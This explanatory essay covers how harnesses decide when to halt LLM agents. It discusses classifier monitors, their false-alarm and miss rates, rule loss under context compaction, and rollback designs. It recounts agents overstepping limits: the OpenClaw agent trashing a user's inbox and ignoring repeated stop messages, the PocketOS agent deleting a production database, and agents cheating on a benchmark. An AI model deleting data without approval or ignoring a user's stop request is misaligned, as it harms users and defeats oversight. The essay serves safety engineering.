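$$1-(1-\alpha)^n.$$

With a 1% false-alarm rate and 200 independent checks, a sound run has about an 87% chance of triggering at least one false alarm. A harness that aborts at the first alarm would let only about 13% of sound runs finish. To keep the chance of a false alarm during a run below 10%, the rate for each check must be below $1-0.9^{1/200}$, or about 0.05%. To be 95% confident that a check meets this standard, a tester would need to run it on about 6,000 acceptable cases without a false alarm.

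| False-alarm rate per check | 14 checks | 200 checks | 1,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13% | 87% | almost 100% |
| 0.4% | 5% | 55% | 98% |
| 0.05% | 0.7% | 10% | 39% |

The column for 14 checks applies to a 200-action run in which the harness reviews only the actions that leave the sandbox, assuming they make up 7.2% of the total, as in OpenAI's snapshot. Cutting the number of checks from 200 to 14 helps about as much as making each check fourteen times more accurate.

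The 0.4% row is a measurement from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which reports that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 tool calls by the company's employees. A fast filter first flags 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of dangerous ones, then a slower stage reconsiders whatever was flagged. The second stage lowers false alarms to 0.4% but raises misses to 17%. Anthropic measured the misses on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, so the true miss rate after both stages could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

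If every false alarm ended the run, a false-alarm rate of 0.4% would still be too high for long tasks. Claude Code therefore blocks the action and lets the agent look for another way, so a false alarm usually leads to only one retry. After 3 blocks in a row or 20 in total, the harness stops the agent and asks the user, or ends the process if no user is available. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex interrupts the current turn after 3 denials in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews.

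These limits make false halts rare. If false alarms were independent, a run of 200 checks at Anthropic's false-alarm rate would have about a 1 in 80,000 chance of producing three in a row. The real chance is surely higher, because an agent often retries something similar after a block. Anthropic's limit on total blocks will eventually stop any agent that runs long enough, since false alarms alone reach 20 after about 5,000 checks on average. OpenAI's rolling window avoids this, but it would never stop an agent whose every sixth request is denied, whereas Anthropic's limit would stop that agent after its twentieth block.

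Allowing retries also gives a dangerous plan more chances to succeed. If an agent tries three different harmful actions in a row, and the classifier independently misses each with a probability of 17%, there is a 43% chance that at least one gets through before the third block stops the run. That risk may be tolerable for ordinary coding, but one failed check before step 7 should halt the database move.

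The error rate can differ from check to check. As with the running total of risk, adding up the rates for the individual checks gives an upper limit for the whole run. A company willing to interrupt 10% of its sound runs could therefore allow 8% at step 7, before the deletion, and divide the other 2% among the remaining checks. This makes the check at step 7 much more sensitive while still interrupting at most 10% of sound runs.

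*Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a related idea to save computing. Simple probes are trained to predict failure from the model's internal activations, starting with the first round of interaction. The error budget for each early check is chosen so that a set share of eventually successful runs passes every check. With that share set at 90%, the method saved 1.5 to 8.8 times as much computing as the best single check.

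### When every check misses the same danger

Real errors tend to cluster. Suppose the average false-alarm rate is still 1%, but all the false alarms come from the 5% of sound runs that mention a production database, where each check has a 20% chance of firing. Over 200 checks, nearly all of those runs are interrupted and none of the others are. The company loses about 5% of its sound runs, instead of the 87% it would lose if false alarms were independent. But the lost runs all mention a production database, so restarting them won't help.

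Correlation between checks makes misses more common. If three checks each missed a danger 17% of the time and their errors were independent, all three would miss it only 0.5% of the time. But if the classifier misses the same 17% of dangers every time, adding more checks doesn't lower the miss rate.

Anthropic's findings suggest that its classifier is closer to the second case. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a pull request (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The user's words stay in the record, so another check by the same model can easily misread them again. Performance may be much worse when instructions are deliberately vague. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s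 Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* cites a small stress test in which auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went too far.

A different kind of reviewer doesn't necessarily fix this. In Anthropic's study, the classifier let 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands through, and the testers refused 6 of those. Requiring both to approve would therefore have reduced the misses only from 116 to 110. If the two had made their mistakes independently, the testers would have refused about 16. Careful engineers would presumably have done better, but the commands the classifier missed seem to have looked harmless to people too.

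The information available to a second check matters as much as who performs it. Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but its designers removed the agent's own commentary and most of the tool output. That prevents the agent's arguments from influencing the classifier and keeps out malicious instructions hidden in web pages. It also means that the classifier's input might contain no evidence of the 300 missing customers. If the company had asked for the old database to be deleted after the move, the deletion would look fully authorised.

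This kind of permission check is useful, but it can't replace the acceptability test, which depends on everything that has happened in the run. For step 7, the harness could count the records in both databases itself and refuse the deletion if the totals differ. That check would miss some problems, such as records that contain the wrong data, but it wouldn't misread consent as the classifier tends to.

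### Whether agents know when to quit

An agent can also apply the test itself. Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, tested 12 model configurations on 144 scenarios from ToolEmu. In this benchmark, a language model simulates the tools, so agents can mishandle bank transfers, medical records or door locks without harming anyone. The users in these scenarios mean well but leave out something important. In one example, the user asks the agent to give Alice Smith delivery access without making clear which Alice Smith they mean.

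Each model ran with three prompts. The first didn't mention quitting, and the second said the agent could quit at any time. The third required it to quit if it couldn't rule out negative consequences or needed more information to act safely. Another model, Qwen3-32B, scored safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3.

Just offering agents the option to quit raised the average safety score by 0.17. The explicit instruction raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. Bonagiri and colleagues conclude that agents have a "compulsion to act" that the option alone doesn't overcome.

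| Model | Quit rate with explicit instruction | Safety, before and after | Helpfulness, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 72% | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.78 → 0.81 |

Results varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. Claude 4 Sonnet became much safer while losing almost no helpfulness, whereas GPT-4o lost more than a quarter of its helpfulness. GPT-5 rarely quit but still ended up nearly as safe as Claude 4 Sonnet, because it was already handling more of the scenarios safely. Llama 3.1 8B ignored the instruction. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the differences between them matter more than the exact scores.

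The study is good evidence that wording affects whether agents quit, but it doesn't show that they quit at the right times. Every scenario contained a trap, so the experiment couldn't measure how often the same prompt would make an agent abandon a sound task. The phrase "cannot rule out negative consequences" applies to almost anything an agent does to a live database. Quitting also couldn't lower helpfulness much, because most models already scored only around 1 out of 3.

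*Runaway is Ashamed, But Helpful* (2025) studies early exit in embodied environments, where an agent moves around and handles objects. These agents can get stuck repeating the same actions. Repetition is fairly easy to detect, but a rule against it would not have helped PocketOS, where a single call caused the damage.

Agents in ordinary use stop themselves. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it also asked more often than users interrupted it. Claude most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). It stopped to request missing credentials or access in 12% of cases, as the PocketOS agent should have done, and to get approval before acting in 11%.

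Claude asks more questions on harder tasks, which suggests that it has some sense of its own uncertainty. Anthropic cautions that it may still stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. These figures don't show how often Claude carried on when it should have stopped, which is the most important number for an abort rule.

### Predicting failure partway through

Asking an agent how confident it is would be an easy way to decide whether to continue. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this with five open-weight models on three sets of difficult research questions. The agents could make up to 80 tool calls per run to search the web and read pages, and had to report their confidence from 0 to 100 at each step.

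The results use AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen successful run has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen failed one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Confidence at the final step had an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through the run, confidence and all the measures based on the probabilities of the model's words scored 0.60 or lower, and 90% of the way through they were all still below 0.70.

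The agents were also far too optimistic. At the halfway point, their average confidence was 77%, but only 31% of the runs succeeded. Treating any confidence below 90% at that point as a warning caught 96% of the failures, but only 64% of the warnings were correct. Flagging every run in that set would have been correct 62% of the time.

Li and colleagues attribute much of this to agents changing direction. On one benchmark, agents detectably changed approach at least once in 87% of runs, and 8.5 times per run on average. An agent's confidence in a line of search is a poor predictor of the outcome if the agent is about to drop that line. Agents changed direction less on coding tasks, where earlier commands leave lasting effects. On those tasks, confidence halfway through a run scored between 0.66 and 0.78 for the three models tested.

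For research tasks, Li and colleagues recommend letting the agent finish and restarting if its final confidence is low, because this worked better than interrupting it along the way. It works because searching the web changes almost nothing. It is bad advice for the database move, because the old database is already gone by the time low confidence is discovered at step 10.

Monitors trained on recorded runs may give earlier warnings. *PrefixGuard* (2026) learns to estimate risk from unfinished runs, using only records of past runs and whether they succeeded. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) finds that when tools return unreliable information, simple features of the first tool call, such as how many words the question shares with the result, already help to predict failure. *AgentForesight* (2026) trains a small auditor to continue or raise an alarm at each step. The auditor was better at finding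 the decisive error than larger models such as GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. But several language models chose its training labels by consensus, so it may have learned any mistakes those models share.

Training on final outcomes can also mislabel the early steps of a failed run. If a run goes wrong at step 40, its first 39 steps may have been fine, and an alarm at step 5 would be a mistake even though the run eventually failed. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) marks the first critical error that the agent doesn't correct and treats only what follows as a path to failure, which makes its labels better suited to an abort rule.

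A monitor can also look accurate just by recognising hard tasks. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) therefore tests how well monitors separate successes from failures when the same model attempts the same task. Knowing that a task is hard can help someone decide whether to start a run, but it doesn't help the agent tell whether the current attempt has gone wrong. The paper also describes FailFast–RestartSmart, a system trained partly on such pairs of successes and failures. At a false-positive rate of 5%, it used 14.6% to 20.4% fewer tokens by restarting unpromising runs.

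Most of these systems predict whether the agent will complete its task, not whether its remaining plan is acceptable. A research agent that never finds its answer usually harms nobody. But an agent that completes the database move and publishes the customer list along the way counts as a success in the training data, unless the definition of success rules out such harm.

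## Keeping the rule in force through a long run

To apply the abort rule at step 7, the harness or the agent needs the remaining plan, the rule itself, and the relevant history. Any of these can be lost during a long run.

### Finding the remaining plan

The database agent started with a list of ten steps, but many agents never write one. In a common design called ReAct, the model looks at the latest result, chooses one action and repeats. At step 4 of a migration, such an agent may not have planned step 7, so an acceptability test can be applied only to the next action. The test is then no better than a simple execution monitor and would allow the deletion.

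If an agent writes a plan, the harness may just place it in the model's context, where the model is free to depart from it. Alternatively, a program called an executor can work through the plan and give the model one step at a time.

*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera et al., 2026) tested both arrangements with three open-weight models on household, web and software-repair tasks. When the plan was only context, a run counted as faithful if the agent carried out every checkable step in the declared order. On three of the four benchmarks, 12% to 45% of runs were faithful, depending on the model. On the fourth, a set of web tasks, 42% to 68% were. Agents followed longer plans much less often. In the household tasks, they followed 37–50% of plans with four or five steps, 5–21% of those with six or seven, and almost none of the longer ones. A ten-step database plan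 would be in the last group.

These percentages are rough. On a sample of household runs, the automatic check agreed only weakly with two human annotators, who agreed just as weakly with each other, so even people often disagree about whether an agent followed its plan. The check also ignored extra actions between the planned steps, which is reasonable for measuring faithfulness, but those actions are a large part of what an abort rule has to catch. An agent could carry out all ten steps in order, add an unplanned deletion, and still pass. The PocketOS deletion was an action of this kind.

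A plan's judged quality is also a weak predictor of the agent's success. In the household tasks, the correlation between the two never exceeded 0.18.

DeepSeek-V4 completed 48% of the household tasks with the plan as context, but 84% with an executor that split the task into subgoals. It reached 92% with an executor that carried out several candidate plans and kept the best result, but that method doesn't suit actions that can't be undone, such as deleting a company's database. An executor that revised the rest of the plan as results came in reached only 63%. That executor may still suit an abort rule best, because there is always a current list of steps to test. Even then, a step such as "check the copy" can involve many tool calls that aren't on the list.

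Agents also depart from a plan because of habits learned in training. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) examined 21,120 runs of a coding agent instructed to find a bug, reproduce it, patch it and test the patch. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproducing the easier bugs. When told to patch first and reproduce afterwards, Devstral-small still reproduced the bug first. Repeating the plan every five steps raised the success rate of all four models but clearly improved compliance in only one.

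For an abort rule, it therefore makes sense to define the remaining plan as what the agent is likely to do from here on, and to treat the written plan as evidence of that. Before step 7, where a mismatch between the two matters most, the harness can require the agent to submit the exact tool calls it still intends to make, test that list, and refuse any other call until the agent submits a new list that passes.

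### Rules that fade while still in view

A model can stop following an instruction that is still in its context. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) ran scripted debugging sessions under eight formatting rules. Some rules required something, such as an incident number in every response, and others prohibited something, such as bullet points. Mistral Large 3 obeyed the ban on bullet points 73% of the time at turn 5 but only 33% at turn 16, while it always included the incident number. Two of the other three models with equally detailed results showed the same pattern. Gemma 4 31B hardly broke any rule.

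An abort rule is mostly a prohibition, and prohibitions are more fragile than requirements. If a log shows that the agent still adds its ticket number to every message, that is no evidence that it still observes the ban on deleting unverified data. However, Gamage tested a ban on bullet points and did not test whether bans with real consequences fade at the same rate.

### The OpenClaw inbox

Context compaction can remove the rule. Compaction replaces an agent's long working record with a shorter summary that fits the model's input limit. According to *Slipstream* (2026), it is now routine in long runs, and agent software often triggers it well before the context is full because models become less accurate as the context grows.

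In February 2026, an agent apparently lost its abort rule this way. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and connect to services such as email. Yue asked it to suggest what to archive or delete from an inbox, adding "don't action until I tell you to". According to Yue's posts, which Willison (2026) reproduces, this had worked well on a toy inbox, but the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the agent lost the instruction.

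Yue's screenshot of the chat shows the agent running commands to find and trash old messages. The agent labelled one command a "nuclear option" that would trash everything from before 15 February except emails on a keep list. Yue asked what was going on at 6:00 pm, then told the agent not to do that at 6:01, to stop and not do anything at 6:02, and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent carried on, with a note to keep looping until it had cleared everything old.

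Yue could not stop the agent from a phone and ran to the Mac mini hosting it. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that Yue ended the processes there. The agent later apologised and said it would save the instruction as a permanent rule. Yue called the episode a rookie mistake.

The deletions began because the agent no longer had, or no longer followed, the rule to wait. They continued because the harness kept passing on tool calls despite Yue's messages. These are separate failures. If the agent had followed the rule, Yue would not have needed to stop it. Even with the rule gone, a working stop channel would have limited the damage.

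CoClaw's *Summer Yue and the Inbox Deletion That Made Approval Feel Fragile* notes that OpenClaw's documentation lists plain phrases such as "stop" for interrupting the agent, and warns that a session can keep running after the user's device disconnects. Commenters told Yue that a plain "stop" is hard-coded. None of the messages visible in the screenshot was exactly that word, so the harness may have passed them to the model as ordinary conversation. This is a guess, but it would explain why three increasingly blunt messages had no effect. Users shouldn't have to remember an exact phrase to stop an agent.

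Nearly all of this rests on Yue's own account. The screenshot supports her claim about the ignored messages, but CoClaw found no public session logs and no post-mortem from OpenClaw's developers, so compaction's role is plausible but unconfirmed. Reports also differ on how much Yue lost. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says that the agent attempted to delete emails, while an AI-generated summary, OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*, says that it deleted hundreds.

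### What summaries leave out

Experiments make Yue's explanation more credible. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) re-created the inbox task in 100 sessions with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. The agent deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction and a message telling it to continue, it deleted email without approval in 30 sessions. The summary had dropped the approval rule in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted email in 28 of them (37%). It did so in 2 of the 25 sessions (8%) where the rule survived.

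When the researchers restated the rule just after compaction, the agent still deleted email in 13 sessions. A summary can misstate the task as well as omit a rule. In one session, the summary changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional mail and spam.

The message to continue may have caused some of the deletions, since the agent received it only after compaction. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, controls for this by giving agents the same forbidden request with and without compaction. None of the seven models broke the rule when they could see the full history, but they broke it in 30% of runs after compaction. In 81 runs that Chen examined more closely, agents never broke a rule that the summary included, but broke 40% of those it omitted.

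Violations of company-specific rules, such as a ban on emailing outsiders, rose the most, from zero to 50%, compared with 6% for actions that models tend to refuse anyway. But attempts to destroy a production database still rose from zero to 14%.

The model that wrote the summary affected rule-breaking more than the model that acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke the company-specific rules in 7% of runs when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from summaries by DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Chen deliberately made compaction aggressive, so violation rates may be lower in practice. Rules survived 88% of the time in 300-word summaries but only 23% in 15-word ones.

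Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, studied stronger models on realistic long tasks. In one benchmark, agents had to rebuild a program without copying it, going online or wrapping the original. On average, the first summary omitted about one of these three rules and the tenth omitted about two, even though the prompt included an explicit request for constraints that should persist. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.5 rules per summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.7. The lost rules did not explain cheating in these runs, because the agents that cheated had started before the first compaction.

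On that benchmark, compacting more often made little difference to scores, so a developer who watched only the scores would not notice that the rules were gone. This is probably because an agent can reread its files to find out what it has built, but a prohibition may exist only in the conversation. In 44 real coding sessions, summaries dropped 6% of users' requests for features, 36% of their instructions about how to work, and 37% of those about what to leave alone.

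Compaction also shortens the history that the acceptability test depends on. If $\hat{h}_t$ is the summary that replaces $h_t$, the agent checks its plan against $A(\hat{h}_t)$ instead of $A(h_t)$. If the summary omits the 300 missing customers, the agent could apply the rule correctly and still delete the only complete copy. Compaction can also drop the running total of risk and the record of plans the agent has turned down. The harness should store all of this information outside the model's context.

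Protecting the wording of a rule is fairly easy. Chen's harness reinserted the rule after every compaction, which took about 47 tokens (words or parts of words), and violations fell back to zero. Compaction did no harm when the rule was in the system message, the standing instructions that many harnesses leave intact. Users also add rules midway through a run, as Yue did. To preserve these, Wang and colleagues use a separate extractor that collects the user's constraints and appends them to each summary. It kept over 90% of them, compared with 17% for ordinary compaction.

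### Three places for the rule

| Where the rule is | What keeps it in force | How it can fail | In Yue's inbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's instructions | The harness reinserts it after compaction | The model overlooks or misreads it | The agent reads again that it must wait |
| A second model that judges | Each check starts with a fresh copy of the rule | The judge lacks information or misjudges it | The judge compares each deletion with Yue's messages |
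| Fixed code in the harness | It runs whatever the context contains | Nobody has expressed the danger in code | The delete command stays locked until Yue approves |

Instructions take the least work to add and can cover situations nobody foresaw, but the agent has to apply them to itself in the middle of a task. A second model that checks the agent has no task of its own to finish and a much shorter record to read. It can still mistake a vague request for consent, as Claude Code's classifier did in most of the misses Anthropic examined.

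### Trigger, condition, response

Fixed rules come from runtime verification, the practice of checking a program against a formal specification while it runs. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) adapts this practice to language-model agents with a small language for writing rules. In its example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob, which is the name of the user's son but might also be the name of a new colleague.

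1. The trigger is a bank transfer. AgentSpec sits inside the agent's loop and intercepts the transfer after the model has proposed it but before the bank receives it.
2. The condition is that the recipient is not a verified family member. A short function tests this. If Bob is the son, the transfer goes ahead.
3. The response is to ask the user. The agent makes the transfer if the user approves and otherwise gives it up. A rule can also stop the run, carry out a prepared action or make the model reconsider.

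For the database move, the trigger would be any call that deletes a storage volume, the condition would be that the two record counts differ, and the response would be to stop. AgentSpec responds only if every condition in a rule holds, so the company would need a separate rule to stop deletions that nobody has approved.

The developers tested AgentSpec on a coding agent instructed to write dangerous programs. The rules flagged 333 of 364 programs (91%), excluding two categories in which the agent never wrote the intended flaw. Of the 333 flagged programs, 58 turned out to be harmless. Most of the misses were side-channel flaws, where a program leaks secrets indirectly, for example through how long it takes to run. The rules caught only 3 of 25 of those.

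On household tasks, the rules prevented every hazardous action in ten categories, and the agent's completion rate on safe tasks fell only from 59% to 54%. In eight driving scenarios, a self-driving system that had been breaking traffic laws complied every time.

The developers wrote the coding rules from descriptions of the same dangers that appear in the test, so these results show that code can express many known hazards, but not that a company would think of them in advance. A language model can help write the rules, but the household rules that OpenAI's o1 produced caught only 71% of the hazards. Still, a person can read and test such rules before the run starts.

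### Estimating the chance of a bad state later

AgentSpec responds to the agent's current action. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor, originally called Pro2Guard, that predicts what the agent will do next from records of earlier runs, so it doesn't need a written plan.

A domain expert first chooses a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away too long. Each combination of answers is a state, and at least one state is unsafe. ProbGuard then counts how often the agent moved from each state to each of the others. An agent in the kitchen with the stove off turned it on in 31 of 184 recorded moves, about 17%. ProbGuard adds one to the count of every possible move, so it doesn't treat a move as impossible just because no recorded run contained it.

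The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. The chance of staying safe from state $s$ is the average of the chances from each possible next state $s'$, weighted by how likely the agent is to go there:

$$P_{\text{safe}}(s)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s)\,P_{\text{safe}}(s').$$

The value is 0 in an unsafe state and 1 in any state from which the agent can no longer reach one. Suppose that after copying the database but before checking it, an agent verifies the copy 80% of the time, copies it again 15% of the time, and deletes the original 5% of the time. If a verified copy makes the rest of the run safe, then

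$$P_{\text{safe}} = 0.8 + 0.15\,P_{\text{safe}}, \qquad P_{\text{safe}} = \frac{0.8}{0.85} \approx 0.94.$$

ProbGuard intervenes when this number falls below a threshold $\theta$, so this agent could continue at a threshold of 0.9 but not at 0.95. This is the risk-limit test with $r_{\max}=1-\theta$. On household tasks with GPT-4o-mini, the choice of threshold and response made a large difference:

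| Response | Threshold $\theta$ | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 41% | 59% |
| Stop the run | 0.3 | 29% | 49% |
| Stop the run | 0.5 | 21% | 41% |
| Stop the run | 0.7 | 5% | 20% |
| Stop the run | 0.9 | 3% | 10% |
| Warn the model | 0.9 | 14% | 48% |

Per 100 runs, the strictest stopping rule prevented 38 unsafe runs but reduced the number of completed tasks by 49. That could be worthwhile before deleting a company's only database, but not before wiping a table. Warning the model prevented 27 unsafe runs and reduced completed tasks by only 12. But the model can ignore the warning, which is text that ProbGuard adds to the prompt, so the harness should stop the run before an action that can't be undone.

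ProbGuard can also monitor systems that don't use language models. In a test on a driving simulator, earlier warnings came with more false alarms. At a threshold of 0.3, ProbGuard warned of violations up to 16 seconds ahead and flagged no safe drives. At 0.7, it warned up to 39 seconds ahead but flagged every safe drive.

The predictions are only as good as the chosen facts. If nobody includes "records are missing" among them, a run that has lost the records of 300 customers is in the same state as a sound run and gets the same estimate. ProbGuard learned each model from 30 recorded runs, but a formal guarantee on the estimate would require at least 185. The recorded runs describe one agent, so a company that switches to a new language model would need to collect new ones.

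### What code can express

Code enforces a rule reliably, but only as far as someone has managed to express the rule in code. AgentSpec's rule against water damage stops a household agent from pouring water onto anything that isn't on a list of things that may get wet. The list includes houseplants but not laptops, so the agent can water the plants but can't pour water on a laptop. If the list leaves out the sink, the rule also stops the agent from harmlessly pouring water into it. And because the rule applies only to pouring, it doesn't stop the agent from dropping a full mug on the laptop. A language model would probably recognise that the sink is safe and the mug is not, but it might also lose the rule during compaction or decide that the user wouldn't mind.

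The database company can divide the work between code and a second model. Code can lock the deletion, store the rule and the results of the checks, and compare the record counts. If the counts differ by 300, the second model can read the stored results, not a summary, and judge whether the missing records are customers or duplicates that the company wanted to remove. If the model gives an uncertain answer or none, the deletion stays locked.

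Yue's rule needed even less judgement. The harness could have withheld the delete command until Yue pressed a button to approve a specific list of emails, and compaction would not have unlocked it. Yue would still have had to notice if the list included an email worth keeping.

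## Halting without leaving damage behind

A harness can stop an agent by refusing its next tool call, but this does not stop processes the agent has already started. If the database agent started a copying job on the new server, the job may run for hours after the halt with nobody checking the result.

*Abortable plans* (Yudkowsky, 2016) gives an extreme example in which an AI told to paint a car pink starts by building self-replicating nanomachines to do the painting. A shutdown button would switch off the AI but might leave the nanomachines working. An abort button would work only if the AI had built the nanomachines so that a single instruction, given at any time, made all of them destroy themselves, including the copies. Yudkowsky calls a plan abortable if the AI can readily change it so that its impact on the world is very low, counting both the part already carried out and the abort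 itself.

### A condition on every step

The abort rule asks whether the agent may continue. Abortability asks whether it could stop. Let the abort plan $c_t$ be the actions that would follow a halt just before step $t$, and let $D(h_t, c_t)$ be the lasting damage expected from everything done so far together with those actions. If the company will tolerate damage up to $d$, the plan is abortable when

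$$D(h_t, c_t) \le d \quad \text{for every step } t.$$

The agent must be able to halt without leaving damage behind after any reasonably likely sequence of events, including one in which a step fails. A halt can also come partway through a step, so the agent should divide long steps into parts that are safe to stop between.

Yudkowsky also wants the abort to need as little further action from the AI as possible. This matters for language-model agents because the fault may be in the agent itself. An abort plan with two calls that the harness can make by itself is much better than one with forty calls that depend on the model's judgement.

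The original ten-step plan meets the condition through step 6, because the company can discard the copy. It fails the condition just before step 8, when the old database is gone and the applications have nothing to connect to. The condition allows irreversible steps that do no lasting damage, such as deleting a database that nobody needs.

An abort plan should end in a safe state, in which the halted task does no further harm. This is often the state the task started from, but not always. For example, once applications have used a new database for a day, switching back to the old one would lose the customer records added that day. It is then safer to stay on the new database and keep the old one as a reference.

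### Moving the point of no return

The simplest improvement to the database move is to delete the original last, which takes no extra work. The agent would connect the applications at step 7, remove the old passwords at step 8, write the report at step 9 and delete the old database at step 10. A halt after the deletion would no longer leave the applications without a database, which is what made such a halt so harmful in the earlier calculation.

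But the new order makes the connection step harder to reverse. If 40 customers an hour register in the new database and a fault appears after five hours, switching back loses 200 registrations. The company can avoid this by copying new records back to the old database for a few days.

The agent could also delay the deletion by first cutting off all access to the old database and leaving it in place for two weeks. If a forgotten program still depends on the database, the program will fail and somebody can restore access in a minute. Railway's 48-hour window for undoing deletions gives its customers similar protection.

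A backup made before an irreversible step should be stored where the agent's credentials can't reach it, unlike PocketOS's backups. Someone should also restore it at least once before the step, because an untested backup may be incomplete or unreadable.

A dry run shows what a step would do without doing it. Before deleting a volume, for example, the harness could list the volume's contents and the environment it belongs to. Such a list might have exposed the PocketOS agent's wrong guess about the test environment. The results of a dry run can go out of date, so if a user approves a list of 50 old emails for deletion, the harness should delete exactly those 50 and not repeat the search, which might now return 60.

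### Undoing steps in reverse

Some steps have to happen early and may need undoing later. Database engineers handle this with sagas, a method Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed in 1987. An ordinary database transaction either takes effect completely or not at all, and other users may have to wait for the records it is using. This works when a transaction takes a fraction of a second, but according to *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026), it can cause severe slowdowns or force one rollback after another when transactions are long or highly concurrent.

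A saga splits the work into short transactions $T_1, \dots, T_n$, each of which takes effect immediately, and gives each one a compensating transaction $C_i$ that undoes its effects. If the saga fails after step $j$, the system carries out the compensations in reverse:

$$T_1, T_2, \dots, T_j, C_j, \dots, C_2, C_1.$$

Suppose the database agent rents a server, copies the records to it and redirects the applications there. To undo this, the harness points the applications back at the old database, erases the copy and cancels the server. If it cancelled the server first, the applications would go down.

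Other people and programs can see a saga's intermediate states and act on them. A billing agent might send invoices from the new database before the harness switches the applications back, and switching back doesn't recall them. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) notes that when several agents' actions interleave, rolling back one agent may require coordination with the others.

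Compensations can also fail. If a rollback needs seven of them, and each works 98% of the time independently of the others, the rollback succeeds only about 87% of the time. Retrying each failed compensation once raises this to about 99.7%, if the second attempts are just as reliable and independent. But retrying is safe only when doing something twice is harmless, which is true of erasing a partial copy but not of issuing a refund.

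### Undo for language-model agents

Developers of a conventional program know its steps in advance and can write a compensation for each, but an agent chooses many of its steps as it goes. According to *Robust Agent Compensation*, a recovery system then has to find, for every tool call, the operation that undoes it and the inputs that operation needs, such as a booking number. A developer can instead prompt the agent to recover, but the model then has to infer the operation and its inputs from its context and the tool descriptions. If compaction has removed the booking number, the agent may be unable to cancel the booking.

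*SagaLLM* (2025) deals with this by saving each step's inputs, outputs and reasoning, and recording which steps depend on which. It can therefore undo an operation from much earlier in the run, even if the agent that carried it out is no longer available. According to *POLAR* (2026), a language model writes SagaLLM's recovery logic, so a company would want to test the compensations before relying on them.

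*CoAgent* (2026) builds each tool with a way to undo its action. A tool that deletes a database, for example, has three parts: the first saves a copy of the structure and all the records, the second deletes the database, and the third can restore it. The copy has to be saved first because the deletion destroys the information needed to reverse it. CoAgent discards the copy when the session commits, so the deletion can't be undone after that. A company that might take two weeks to notice that 300 customer records are missing should keep the copy for longer.

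Another system, STRATUS, keeps a stack of the actions it has taken, and a separate undo agent can reverse them. STRATUS uses a single measure of severity to decide whether to keep or reverse a group of changes. This rule is easy to automate, but STRATUS could keep a harmful change if the measure doesn't capture the harm.

POLAR is designed to prevent the problem instead. It works out how a proposed call could be reversed and rejects the call if its reversibility is too low. However, it may miss some effects because it checks the call against the information it has about the current state and doesn't simulate the complete result.

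A harness should store the undo record on a separate system so that the record survives if the agent fails, and the agent shouldn't be able to delete it. DeepSeek Harness keeps its session log in the same process as the sessions, and in a fault test reported in *Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host agents* (2026), it lost every session that the fault hit.

### What nobody can undo

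*Revisable by Design* (2026) separates the agent's context, which the harness can always roll back by cutting off the latest part, from the state of the outside world, which it can only partly roll back. The paper sorts actions into four classes:

| Class | Example in the database move | After a halt |
|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | Count the records | Nothing to undo |
| Reversible | Redirect an application | Redirect it back |
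| Compensable | Rent a server for a month | Cancel it and lose the fee |
| Irreversible | Email every customer about the move | Send a correction |

Actions in the first class can still disclose information. A web lookup doesn't normally change anything, but an agent that puts a customer's tax number in the web address has disclosed it to whoever runs the site. Deleting the request from the agent's context doesn't undo the disclosure. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) treats disclosure explicitly in its own classification.

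The classifier in *Can You Undo It?* uses a record describing each tool and the details of the call, without consulting a language model. This makes it predictable, but somebody still has to write a correct record. For example, before Railway changed its API, a record that described every volume deletion as recoverable would have been wrong.

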